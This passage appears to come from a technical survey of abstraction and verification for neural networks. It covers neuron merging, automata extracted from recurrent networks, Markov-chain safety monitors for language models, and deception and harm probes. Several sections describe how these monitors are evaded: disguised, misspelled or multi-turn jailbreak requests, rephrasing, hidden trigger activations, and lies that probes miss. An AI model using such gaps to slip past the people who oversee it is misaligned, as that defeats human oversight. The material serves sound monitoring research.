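c = max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂)

The output is a + b + c, and both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The claim that the output never exceeds 10 is true, because the highest possible output is 7, at the input (1, 0).

The largest incoming weights are 4 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, so merging all three neurons gives an output of 3 · max(0, 4x₁ − x₂). At (1, 0) this output is 12, which is above the limit. The original network outputs 7 for the same input, so the counterexample is false.

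To refine the small network, the method picks one original neuron to separate from the merged one. For each incoming connection, it multiplies the difference between the original and merged weights by the difference between the two neurons' values on the counterexample. The neuron with the largest product leaves the group. On the input (1, 0), neuron a has the value 1 and the merged neuron has 4, and their weights for x₁ are also 1 and 4, so the product is 3 × 3 = 9. The largest product is 4 for c and 0 for b. Separating a gives the output

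max(0, x₁ − 2x₂) + 2 · max(0, 4x₁ − x₂)

This is at most 9, which proves the claim with two neurons instead of three.

The merge is sound only if the values coming into the layer are never negative. For example, with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1, the original network outputs 6 but the fully merged one outputs only 3. Values from an earlier ReLU layer always meet this condition, but an analyst may have to shift the network's inputs to make them nonnegative.

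Unlike the series of cuts toward 0.8, this refinement always ends if each check does, because there are finitely many neurons to separate. If the tool separates them all, it is back to the original network and still has to solve the full problem, after spending time on all the smaller networks.

Elboher and colleagues tested the method on 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden neurons each, using the Marabou verifier. With a limit of 20 hours per claim, Marabou alone settled 35 of 90 claims, and Marabou with merging settled 58. On the claims that both settled, merging cut the median time from almost 18 hours to about 17 minutes. But on 900 claims about small changes to single inputs, Marabou with merging settled 805, fewer than the 893 that Marabou settled alone. On the claims that both settled, the median time with merging was 0.026 seconds, compared with 15 seconds without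 it.

Merging as far as possible from the start was almost always faster than stopping once the small network broke the claim on some test inputs, even though full merging can take more rounds of refinement. The researchers had expected stopping early to help.

These times are now mainly of historical interest, since the winner of the 2026 verification competition often takes about two seconds on such networks. Its branch-and-bound method also refines when its bounds are too loose, but it does so by splitting the problem into cases, without changing the neurons. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* applies refinement to transformers.

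### Neurons that behave alike on a dataset

Merging neurons by their weights ignores how they behave on typical inputs. *DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) runs a dataset through the network, records each neuron's value for every input, and uses k-means to group neurons with similar values. It keeps one neuron from each group, transfers the other neurons' outgoing weights to it, and deletes those neurons.

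Abstraction removed 61.7% of the neurons from a handwritten-digit classifier with six layers of 1,000 neurons, while accuracy on test images fell by only 0.01%. That accuracy was measured on a sample of inputs, so it doesn't guarantee similar accuracy on others.

To transfer proofs to the original network, Ashok and colleagues widen the small network's bounds by the distance between each neuron's record and that of the neuron representing it. They tried this on a network with six layers of 300 neurons, which a standard verifier proved robust for 197 of 200 images in 48 minutes. With 14.7% of the neurons removed, they transferred proofs for 195 images in 36 minutes. With 18.1% removed, they transferred 63 proofs, and with 19.4% removed they transferred none, although the verifier still proved the small network itself robust for 196 images.

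The transfer also has a gap, because the distances come from the recorded inputs but the proofs cover every small change to an image. Two neurons can differ more on a changed image than on the recorded one. For example, the neurons max(0, x) and max(0, 2x − 1) both equal 1 at x = 1, so their recorded distance is zero if the dataset contains only that input. Merging them into the first neuron gives an upper bound of 2.2 on their sum when x is at most 1.1, but the sum can reach 2.3. To make the transfer sound, an analyst would have to bound the difference between the neurons over the whole stated domain.

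### Which activation functions allow merging

In *Abstract Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2020) examine when merging neurons is sound for activation functions other than ReLU. Their merged network can have a range of values for each weight, so it represents every network with weights in those ranges. The merged network is sound if, for each input, at least one of these networks gives the same output as the original.

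They prove that two conditions on the activation function are enough. Its outputs must never be negative, and for any set of inputs, the average of the outputs must equal the function's output at some input between the lowest and highest in the set. Every continuous function meets the second condition.

Leaky ReLU, which in the paper's example halves negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, violates the first condition. Suppose two hidden neurons receive 1 and −1, so their values are 1 and −0.5, and the network outputs each value separately. Merging the neurons leaves one hidden value, which each output multiplies by a weight between 0 and 2. The two outputs can't have opposite signs, so no choice of weights gives 1 and −0.5.

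A simple fix is to find a lower bound on the function's outputs, add a constant that makes them all non-negative, and subtract its effect in the next layer. GELU, a function common in language models, would need this shift because its outputs go down to about −0.17.

Sotoudeh and Thakur show that if an activation function can output both positive and negative numbers, or if it breaks the second condition, merging with ranges of weights is unsound for some network. For a function that jumps, they suggest letting it take any value in the gap at the jump.

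### Explaining single predictions

A more recent use of the loop is to find which parts of an input are enough to determine a network's answer. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) look for a set of pixels that, when held fixed, ensures that no small change to the other pixels can change the predicted class. They call such a set a sufficient explanation, and it is minimal if removing any single pixel from it would break this guarantee.

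The standard method starts with all the pixels and tries to remove them one at a time. Each attempt requires a new proof that the remaining pixels are sufficient, so an image of 784 pixels needs 784 checks on the full network.

Bassan and colleagues do most of these checks on smaller networks. They start with 10% of the neurons and replace the rest with ranges that contain all their possible values. If a check on the smaller network proves that the remaining pixels are sufficient to determine the class, they remove the pixel being tested. If it doesn't, they run the original network on a counterexample from the smaller one. If the class changes there too, they keep the pixel. Otherwise the counterexample is false, and they restore another 10% of the neurons and check again.

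The ranges come from sound bounds over every input the check covers rather than from a dataset, so they avoid the gap in DeepAbstract. For example, if several neurons all stay close to 1 for every allowed change to the image, the abstraction can replace their combined contribution to the next layer with a constant and a small margin of error.

The table compares this method with one that does every check on the full network. The last two columns show the average number of pixels left in the explanation when time ran out. The limits were 100 seconds per image for digits, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for traffic signs.

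| Images | Average time, full network | Average time, with refinement | Pixels left, full network | Pixels left, with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (784 pixels) | 208 seconds | 122 seconds | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 (1,024 pixels) | 1,838 seconds | 1,180 seconds | 449 | 308 |
| Traffic signs (1,024 pixels) | 23,504 seconds | 10,235 seconds | 502 | 231 |

The networks are small. The digit classifier, for example, has seven hidden layers of 200 neurons. Each pixel value can change by at most 0.01 for digits and traffic signs and 0.001 for CIFAR-10, so an explanation shows that the other pixels don't matter if they barely change, but not what happens if they are replaced. A minimal explanation also isn't necessarily the smallest one, because removing pixels in a different order might leave fewer.

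Anchors and SIS, two popular methods that test only sampled changes, found sufficient explanations much less often, for at most 25% of the digit images, 3% of the CIFAR-10 images and 17% of the traffic signs. Anchors took about a second or less per image, far less time than the proofs.

Running out of time matters less here than in the search for an invariant. The method has a proof for each pixel it has removed so far, so the remaining pixels are still a sufficient explanation, though perhaps a larger one than necessary.

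## State machines built by clustering hidden states

Many researchers abstract a network by clustering its recorded hidden states into a state machine. A missing transition means only that no recorded run made that transition.

### The common recipe

The builder records hidden states on a set of inputs, then reduces each one to fewer numbers, typically with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the recordings vary most. Next, the builder divides the reduced space into cells with a grid or a clustering method and counts how often the recorded runs move from each cell to every other. Finally, the builder labels each cell safe or unsafe according to the inputs whose hidden states fall in it. The table compares these steps with what is required to claim that something never happens.

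| Step | What soundness requires | What builders usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Record states | Account for every hidden state that the stated domain can produce | Save the states from a sample of inputs |
| Reduce dimensions | Allow for every state that shares a compressed vector | Drop the directions with little variation |
| Partition | Cover all states, including unrecorded ones | Fit the cells to the recordings |
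| Add transitions | Include a move if any state in the cell can make it | Include a move if a recorded run made it |
| Label cells | Call a cell safe only if every state in it is safe | Use the average or the majority of the recordings |

Reducing dimensions can hide what a safety analyst is looking for. Suppose one activation is zero in every recorded run and jumps to 5 only when a secret trigger phrase appears. PCA drops this activation because it doesn't vary in the recordings. If the other activations look ordinary, the triggered state gets the same label as a harmless one.

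### Grids and clusters for recurrent networks

Researchers first used this method on small recurrent networks trained to accept strings that follow a rule and reject all others. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) can do the same task with a finite set of states. Each symbol moves the DFA from its current state to exactly one next state, and the DFA accepts the string if the last symbol leaves it in a state marked "accept". For example, a DFA needs two states to check whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s, and it switches between them at every 1.

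*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) describes a method that Omlin and Giles published in 1996. The method divides the range of each activation into equal intervals, which splits the space of hidden states into a grid. Starting from the network's initial state, it feeds in every possible symbol, records which cells the resulting states fall in, and repeats this from each new cell. It explores each cell only from the first hidden state found there and assumes that all other states in the cell behave the same way. The midpoint model of the one-neuron network relied on the same assumption and missed the transition into U.

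The number of cells also grows too fast for networks much larger than those of Omlin and Giles, which had 8 activations.

K-means avoids this growth because the builder chooses the number of clusters. But two states in one cluster may move to different clusters on the same symbol, which a DFA doesn't allow. A sound abstraction would keep both moves, but *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) explains that builders commonly keep only the most frequent one. The resulting machine is more accurate on typical strings but would omit a rare move into an unsafe cluster.

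Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that some networks have no faithful state machine of this kind, however small the cells. Kolen simulated a network with three activations that outputs A or B depending on the sign of the first one, starting from 1,000 states within 0.01 of a single point. By the seventh step, the states lay on both sides of the boundary between A and B, and after 50 steps they had spread across the whole region the network visits. Smaller cells would only delay this spread. An abstraction that included every possible transition between cells would still be sound, but it might soon allow almost any behavior and raise constant false alarms.

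Kolen also showed that the choice of cells can change how complex a system appears. An observer who records whether a dot on a spinning wheel is on the left or the right gets sequences that fit one class of grammar. Dividing the same wheel into three regions instead of two gives sequences that require a more powerful class.

Recording hidden states can give an exact machine in one favorable case. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) studies recurrent networks that track whether they have seen an odd or even number of 1s. It treats each hidden vector as a state and follows every symbol from it. If enough vectors coincide, every move leads to a state already on the list, so the list covers every internal state the network can reach. This holds for strings of any length if the vectors are exactly equal, because the same vector and symbol always give the same next vector. Small differences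 grew in Kolen's network, so if the vectors are only very close, the builder also has to show that the differences never grow.

### Refining the cells with a learned automaton

A fixed grid or clustering cannot correct itself when its cells turn out to be too coarse. Weiss and colleagues therefore build two automata at once and use their disagreements to improve both. One comes from L*, a classic algorithm that learns a DFA by asking how selected strings should be classified. The other is an abstraction of the network's hidden states, made with one sample per cell as in the method of Omlin and Giles. The procedure works like this:

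1. L* runs the network on selected strings and proposes the smallest DFA that fits the answers.
2. The abstraction starts with a single cell that contains every hidden state. The program explores the network and the proposed DFA in parallel, pairing each cell it reaches with the DFA's current state.
3. If the network and the DFA classify a string differently, L* receives that string as a counterexample and proposes a new DFA.
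4. If one cell has been paired with two different DFA states, the program finds an ending that the DFA accepts from one state but not from the other. It adds this ending to the two strings that led to the cell and runs the network on both.
5. If the DFA is wrong about either string, L* receives it as a counterexample. If the DFA is right about both, the cell is too coarse, and the program splits it.
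6. The program repeats the comparison until it finds no more conflicts or runs out of time.

For example, if a network accepts strings with balanced parentheses and its abstraction has only one cell, "(" and "((" both lead to that cell. A good DFA puts them in different states, because adding ")" balances the first string but not the second. If the network classifies "()" and "(()" correctly, the hidden states for "(" and "((" cannot share a cell, so the program trains a small classifier to separate them.

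This resembles the general refinement loop and shares one of its strengths. The program runs the network on every counterexample before passing it on, so each counterexample is real and each split is based on actual inputs. A string that the network wrongly accepts therefore proves a "can happen" claim.

Weiss and colleagues' method cannot prove that a network never does something. When a new hidden state lands in a cell that the program has already explored, the program checks how the network classifies the state and which DFA state it matches, but not where it would go next. It can therefore miss a state whose successors differ from those already explored. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the DFA and the automaton built from the cells does not guarantee that either is equivalent to the network. In one of their experiments, the two agreed on a DFA with only two states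 for a network trained on a five-state language. The three DFAs in that batch matched their networks on only about 93% of test strings on average.

Marzouk proves that no algorithm can always decide whether a ReLU recurrent network that assigns probabilities to strings is equivalent to a given probabilistic automaton. Limiting the length of the strings makes the question decidable, but answering it still takes an extremely large amount of computation in the worst case.

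### Perfect test scores and wrong rules

The method of Weiss and colleagues recovered the correct DFA from networks trained on each of the seven Tomita languages, a standard set of simple rules about 0s and 1s. Each extraction took under two seconds. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) also reports faithful automata for all seven, extracted by merging states that behave alike, and reports that more data helped. On networks trained on random ten-state languages, the grid method failed to finish in 1,000 seconds and often produced more than 60,000 states.

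Balanced parentheses are harder, because nesting can go arbitrarily deep and a DFA can only count up to a fixed depth. Weiss and colleagues trained two recurrent networks, a GRU and an LSTM, on about 44,600 strings each, until both classified every training string correctly. The researchers then ran L* for 400 seconds with counterexamples from either their abstraction or random strings.

| Network | Source of counterexamples | Agreement with the network on training strings | Greatest nesting depth learned |
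|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Abstraction | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | Random strings | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | Abstraction | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | Random strings | 94.19% | 3 |

L* learned one more level of nesting from each new counterexample. Near the end of the GRU run, the program found an unbalanced string that the network accepted, despite the network's perfect accuracy in training. Random sampling never found such a string. K-means with up to 100 clusters produced automata that only roughly handled three levels of nesting and accepted some unbalanced strings.

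The 99.98% figure measures how well the DFA imitates the network on strings like those in training. An analyst who checked whether the DFA accepts unbalanced strings could still miss deeper ones that the network accepts. The DFA may also accept strings that the network rejects, or reject strings that the network accepts, among the remaining 0.02%.

An LSTM trained to recognize simple email addresses did even worse on strings outside its training and test sets. It classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly, but the program took less than two seconds to find that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign, and soon found "5x.nem" and "2hs.net" too. Random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds beyond the one supplied at the start. The extraction never converged, and the last DFA it proposed before running out of time had 134 states and did little better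 than chance on the training strings. The method therefore exposed errors in the network without producing an accurate description of what it had learned.

Another network shows that stopping the extraction early can be misleading. It had learned to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order among other letters, again with perfect training and test scores. L* produced the intended DFA after 9.5 seconds, but the program took another 85 seconds to find that the network also accepted "aca11". With a one-minute time limit, the analyst would have had a DFA that matched the intended language but not the network.

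### The same recipe for language models

*LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to large language models. In Llama-7B, the outputs of all 32 layers give 131,072 numbers for each token. LUNA compresses these with PCA, divides the result into cells using a grid or clustering, and counts transitions between cells to build a Markov chain, a model in which each state has a fixed probability of moving to each other state. It then gives each cell the average score of its recorded hidden states for some property, such as truthfulness.

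Song and colleagues define transitions existentially, meaning that one abstract state leads to another if any concrete state in the first can move to a concrete state in the second. But LUNA, their framework, takes its transitions from recorded runs, so it omits any that did not occur in those runs. One of its quality measures counts the states and transitions in test data that did not appear in the recordings. This can reveal gaps, but a good score doesn't show that there are none.

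*Polling Hallucinations in Large Language Models via State Transition Dynamics* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used similar chains to detect false answers. Its tool, PoLLMgraph, learns how a model's activations move between clusters in true answers and in false ones, then checks which pattern a new answer fits better. It uses 250 clusters by default.

In *ReGA* (July 2026), Wei, Wu and Sun reason that a safety monitor can ignore most of what a hidden state encodes. They take middle-layer activations for 512 safe and 128 harmful texts, half of them prompts and half conversations. PCA reduces each vector to 8 numbers, and k-means sorts the results into 32 clusters. A cluster's score is the share of its texts that were safe. The transition probabilities between clusters come from safe texts only, so a low probability means the transition is unusual in safe text.

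To judge a new text, ReGA adds the scores of its last few clusters to the probabilities of the moves between them. It classifies the text as harmful if the total is below a threshold. In one example that covers five tokens, a request for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities is in cluster 8 for three tokens, then in cluster 24 for two. The cluster scores are 0.92 three times and 0.12 twice, for a total of 3.0. The transition probabilities are 0.88 twice, 0.01 and 0.00, for a total of about 1.8. The sum of 4.8 is below the threshold of 5.34, so ReGA flags the request.

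These transitions cannot be used for a sound abstraction, because they don't include the ones that occur only in harmful texts, and a claim that something never happens has to cover those. The omission is useful for a monitor, because it makes the missing transitions stand out when they occur.

### What a high AUROC leaves out

Wei and colleagues tested ReGA on six language models with about 7 billion parameters each. ReGA's average AUROC was 0.975 for prompts and 0.985 for conversations on new texts from the two collections that supplied its training data. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a worse safety score than a randomly chosen safe one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

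A method with a high AUROC can still miss harmful prompts. If 975 of 1,000 harmful prompts score worse than every safe prompt and the other 25 score better than every safe prompt, the AUROC is 0.975. But any threshold that lets any safe prompt through also lets those 25 harmful prompts through, and an attacker who finds one of them can reuse it.

AUROC also depends on the test texts. The table shows how often ReGA judged texts from other sources correctly at two thresholds, averaged over the six models. One threshold gives the best overall accuracy on the training texts, and the other is just low enough to let every safe training text through.

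| Texts | Threshold for best accuracy | Threshold for few false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user prompts | 97% | 98% |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 81% | 74% |
| Harmful requests with role-playing | 48% | 38% |
| Harmful requests with misspellings | 40% | 29% |
| WildJailbreak, complex disguised requests | 14% | 9% |

ReGA rarely blocks ordinary prompts, but it misses about one in five HarmBench requests and about six in seven WildJailbreak prompts. In a test by topic, it caught 72% of requests for hate speech but only 47% of requests for help with crimes. ReGA did poorly throughout on one of the models, Koala, where it had an AUROC of 0.890 for prompts and detected only 43% of HarmBench requests at the more accurate threshold. Wei and colleagues suspect that Koala's activations represent concepts such as safety less clearly.

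### When the next cluster depends on the past

A Markov chain assumes that the next state depends only on the present one. *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) builds on the result that any model that writes text token by token can be represented as a Markov chain. The assumption holds there because the chain runs over the model's output space, and the text so far determines the probability of each next token. A chain over clusters does not satisfy the assumption, because each cluster merges many different texts and hidden states. Song and colleagues acknowledge that each output of a language model depends on all the previous ones.

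The one-neuron network shows how wrong this can be. Suppose an analyst records a huge number of runs with starting states spread evenly from 0 to 0.82, then counts the transitions between L, M and U. Of the steps from M, 54.6% stay in M, 42.6% go to L and 2.8% go to U. Under a chain with these probabilities, a run now in M has a 6% chance of ever reaching U.

The chain's 6% risk estimate is correct for a run that has just started in M. But runs that start below 0.8 gradually leave M for L, so the longer a run stays in M, the more likely it is to reach U. After four steps in M, the remaining runs are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, and all those above 0.8 will reach U, so the true risk for a remaining run is 40%. More recordings would not correct the estimate, because the counts are already right. The error arises because the chain assigns the same risk to every run in M, regardless of how long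 it has been there.

A chain can include more history by using the last two or three labels as its state. *SafetyDrift* (2026) tested this on a monitor that sorts an AI agent's situation into a few safety states. A statistical test clearly rejected the assumption that only the present state matters (p < 0.001), but the added history improved predictions of the next state only slightly. The monitor therefore kept the simpler chain, which takes less than a microsecond per step.

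Memory can matter for safety even when it barely improves prediction of the next state. In the one-neuron example, the most likely next cell after M is always M, however long the run has been there. A model with memory therefore scores no better at predicting the next cell than one without it, even though only the model with memory captures the rise in risk from 6% to 40%.

The results for PoLLMgraph are harder to interpret. On questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, a plain Markov chain over clusters reached an AUROC of 0.72 with Llama-13B. A hidden Markov model, which adds a layer of unobserved states behind the clusters, reached 0.85. Both models also beat a baseline that uses a single token's activations directly. The hidden Markov model's extra states may capture history that the clusters miss, but its improvement over the Markov chain may have another cause, because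 Zhu and colleagues simplify the final calculation by dropping the dependence of each hidden state on the one before it.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes three checks that a builder should run before relying on a chain fitted to an agent's steps: a test of how much history matters, an analysis of uncertainty, and a comparison of how long real runs and the chain take to reach an outcome. The last check would expose the problem in the one-neuron network, where the chain can enter U after one step but real runs need at least four. A chain that passed all three checks would be a better estimate for runs like the recorded ones, but the checks wouldn't rule out an unseen transition.

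### Detectors without proofs

The makers of these tools can fairly say that they never set out to prove anything. Wei and colleagues present ReGA as a detector and compare it with others. At its more accurate threshold, ReGA caught 81% of HarmBench requests. A small neural network trained on the same activations caught 56%, asking the language model itself caught 50%, and a general-purpose chain in the style of LUNA caught 21%. ReGA takes about 0.01 seconds per prompt, while asking the model takes 2.86 seconds. A fast monitor that catches many harmful requests is useful even if it misses others.

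Zhu and colleagues also report limits to PoLLMgraph. When they trained it on some categories of questions and tested it on others, its AUROC fell to about 0.7. They warn that further training of the language model could change what its activations mean.

This defense works as long as people treat the tools as detectors. Wei and colleagues go too far when they write that ReGA "ensures the safety of LLMs during inference", since most disguised requests in their own tests got past it. They also concede that people may not be able to interpret each cluster. A developer can reasonably claim that ReGA caught an average of 81% of HarmBench requests across six models, but not that a model protected by it never answers a harmful request.

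### Extraction methods with guarantees

Some recent work derives state machines for transformers from their mathematics instead of from recordings. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) constructs an exact finite machine for a restricted class of transformers defined by logical tests on the preceding text. Two texts that lead to the same state are interchangeable for everything that follows. The machine can never return to a state it has left, so it cannot switch back and forth to track whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

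Ordinary language models have no such ready-made states. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) describes their states as continuous, distributed and implicit, in contrast to the exact, finite states of automata.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) first rewrites the weighted average over tokens in a one-layer transformer with ordinary softmax attention as a recurrent calculation, which updates a running average and a running total of the weights at each token. This step is exact in principle, but the published formula divides by the total one time too many. For two equally weighted tokens that both have the value 10, the running average should be 10, but the extra division makes it 5.

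The recurrent version still has infinitely many possible states, so Agarwal and colleagues approximate it with a weighted automaton, which has finitely many states and a number on each transition. To score a text, the automaton multiplies the numbers along each path for that text and adds the products. They fit the automaton to a table of the network's outputs on all texts up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, even a length of two requires more than 10 billion rows, so the method is theoretical and not yet usable on real language models.

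They also describe a test that needs only samples of a model's output. It checks, with a chosen level of confidence, whether the model's distribution over texts is within a distance ε of an automaton's. If it is, the probability of any set of texts differs by at most ε/2 between the two. For example, if ε is 0.01 and the automaton never produces a forbidden text, the language model could still produce one in up to 0.5% of its outputs.

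## Probes and learned features as abstractions

A linear probe with a threshold is an abstraction with only two states, "flagged" and "clear". If w is the probe's list of weights and t its threshold, the two concretizations are

γ(flagged) = all h with w·h > t

γ(clear) = all h with w·h ≤ t

A linear probe with a threshold divides the network's activation space into two half-spaces, one on each side of a flat boundary. If a claim that something never happens is based on the probe, it has to hold for every state the network can reach on the side the probe does not flag.

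### What a reading leaves open

Suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ and h₂, and the network's output is unsafe whenever h₁ + 3h₂ exceeds 2. A probe reads only h₁ and flags the state if it is above 1. The probe clears both (0.5, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.6), because h₁ is 0.5 in each. But h₁ + 3h₂ is 1.1 for the first state, which is safe, and 2.3 for the second, which is unsafe. Moving the threshold can't separate them, because the probe doesn't read h₂.

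The probe could still be right on every recorded state. If h₂ happened to be a third of h₁ in all the recordings, the output score would be 2h₁, which exceeds 2 exactly when h₁ exceeds 1. The mistake would appear only when a new kind of input raised h₂ on its own.

### When a reading settles the behavior

If h₂ lies between 0 and 0.3, the output score lies between h₁ and h₁ + 0.9. An h₁ reading up to 1.1 guarantees a safe output, a reading above 2 guarantees an unsafe one, and readings in between can occur with either. The threshold of 1 is therefore sound, although it flags some safe states, such as (1.05, 0). If h₂ can reach 0.6, only readings up to 0.2 guarantee safety.

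In general, let the output be unsafe when a score v·h exceeds c, and scale w to length 1. The analyst can split v into a part along w and a remainder u at right angles to it, which gives

v·h = a(w·h) + u·h

where a is a constant. A reading s guarantees a safe output if a·s plus the largest possible value of u·h is at most c. It guarantees an unsafe output if a·s plus the smallest possible value of u·h is above c. Both extremes range over all states in the stated domain that give the reading s. If the domain puts no limit on the activations, u must be zero, so the probe has to point in exactly the same direction as the output score.

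Even when a probe's direction w is close to the direction v that determines whether the output is unsafe, a wide range of readings can be inconclusive. For normalized vectors of 3,584 numbers, which are at most about 60 long, the reading w·h ranges from −60 to 60. Suppose the output is unsafe when v·h is above zero, and the cosine similarity between v and w is 0.9, where 1 would mean the same direction. Across all such vectors, only a reading below about −26 guarantees a safe output, and only one above about 26 guarantees an unsafe output. The network may never produce most of the vectors that make the readings in between inconclusive, but the analyst has to prove that.

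A verifier can check the condition over a region. It encloses the states that the stated domain can produce, keeps only those that the probe clears, and bounds the output score over what remains. If h₁ in the example ranges from 0 to 1.5 and h₂ from 0 to 0.3, the output score could reach 2.4, but it is at most 1.9 among the states that the probe clears, so clearing a state guarantees safety. If further layers follow, the verifier bounds them too. The range for h₂ must come from the network's weights, not from recorded values.

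### Probes on unfamiliar data

Nobody has a formula like h₁ + 3h₂ for deception or harm, so researchers test these probes on labeled examples. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes for three behaviors on Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the probe with the highest AUROC on each new kind of data.

| Behavior | New kind of data | AUROC on data like the training set | AUROC on new data |
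|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Characters with a reason to lie | 1.000 | 0.706 |
| High-stakes situations | Real conversations | 0.993 | 0.774 |
| Agreeing with a user's false belief | Arithmetic instead of general facts | 0.976 | 0.879 |

The size of the drop depended on how much the test data differed from the training data. The best probe scored 0.992 on a second deception test, which was built much like the training data. An earlier probe on a 70-billion-parameter model had scored 0.964 on the test with lying characters, and Bajwa and Poesio suspect that larger models represent deception more clearly.

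A probe can score poorly even when the activations contain the information it needs. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception. It scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two tests about insider trading and 0.606 on one about sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. Probes trained on the test data scored between 0.869 and 0.950, using only the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most. Yoo and Skapars then used labels from each test to choose 8 to 15 of these directions on average, but still fitted the probe's weights to the role-play data. This raised the two lower scores to about 0.93 and 0.83. The original probe had learned a boundary that worked for role-play but had the wrong orientation for other data, as in the example where h₂ rises with h₁.

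In practice, a developer doesn't have labels for the situations that matter most. When Yoo and Skapars had a language model choose the directions from descriptions of the training examples, the two scores were 0.881 and 0.662.

A single probe may also miss some kinds of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the layer, the facts, the tokens and the instructions that told the model to be honest or deceptive. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. Across ten datasets, a standard probe averaged 0.689 and the best single probe averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset in hindsight raised the average to 0.797. On one test, which pressured models to contradict facts they could otherwise state correctly, the standard probe scored 0.374,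 worse than guessing. Natarajan and colleagues advise developers to decide which kind of deception they want to detect and train a probe for it.

Lies about knowledge are especially hard to detect, because a lie and an honest answer can use the same words. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied a dataset in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. On Llama-3.3-70B, the probe supplied with the benchmark scored 0.12, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The data included 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all read "I do not know the answer." To separate them, Al Zami and colleagues built a direction by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could. It worked on two of four models, worked narrowly on a third, and failed on the fourth. None of the six detectors they tested at thresholds that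 flagged 1% of the honest answers in each of the benchmark's datasets caught half of the lies on any model.

Further experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that their harmful-request probes, which failed on HarmBench, had learned how harmful requests are phrased more than what they ask for. The researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100% in the models and datasets retested. On familiar data, a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes, usually with over 95% accuracy.

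### Probes as cheap monitors

These failures rule out "never" claims, but a probe can still be a good monitor if someone measures its errors on realistic data. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to judge each prompt, because they reuse activations that the model computes anyway. The table compares two probes with a language-model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025).

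| Error | Simple linear probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms on very long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
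| Missed attacks spread over several messages | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The simple probe averages its score over all tokens. If a harmful request takes up 1,000 of 900,000 tokens, it gets about 0.1% of the weight in that average, which explains why this probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt. The improved probe calculates a weighted average for every window of ten tokens and uses the highest one as its score. It needed only short prompts for training, while training a probe on long prompts took 22 times the resources.

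Developers can also use a probe's measured errors to decide when to consult a second model. When the improved probe passed its least certain cases, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the uncertainty ranges were wide. Google now uses probes of this kind in Gemini. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) also recommends probes for detecting lies because they are fast and use little compute, whereas a model prompted to judge a reply often has to write a long answer.

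A developer can therefore state an error rate for each kind of traffic and update it as the traffic changes. These rates don't apply to people who keep rewording a request until it gets through.

### Learned features and the leftover

A sparse autoencoder replaces one hand-picked direction with thousands of learned ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write it as two steps:

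z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The first step computes the list z of feature values. The function σ, often a ReLU, sets most of them to zero. The second step multiplies each feature's value by that feature's fixed direction and adds the results to get ĥ, a reconstruction of h. Training adjusts the weights to make ĥ close to h while keeping few features active. One popular version, TopK, limits the number of active features by keeping only the *k* largest values.

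With a ReLU, a feature is on exactly when a weighted sum of the activations exceeds a threshold, so each feature is a probe learned without labels. Recording which features are on therefore narrows the state down to an intersection of many half-spaces, but the network can still behave differently for different states within it.

Even exact feature values describe the reconstruction ĥ, not the actual state h. The difference e = h − ĥ is the *reconstruction error*. In the earlier example, suppose the features reconstruct a state as (0.5, 0.4), which gives a safe output score of 1.7. If the actual state is (0.5, 0.6), the network's output is unsafe, and a perfect understanding of the features would not reveal it.

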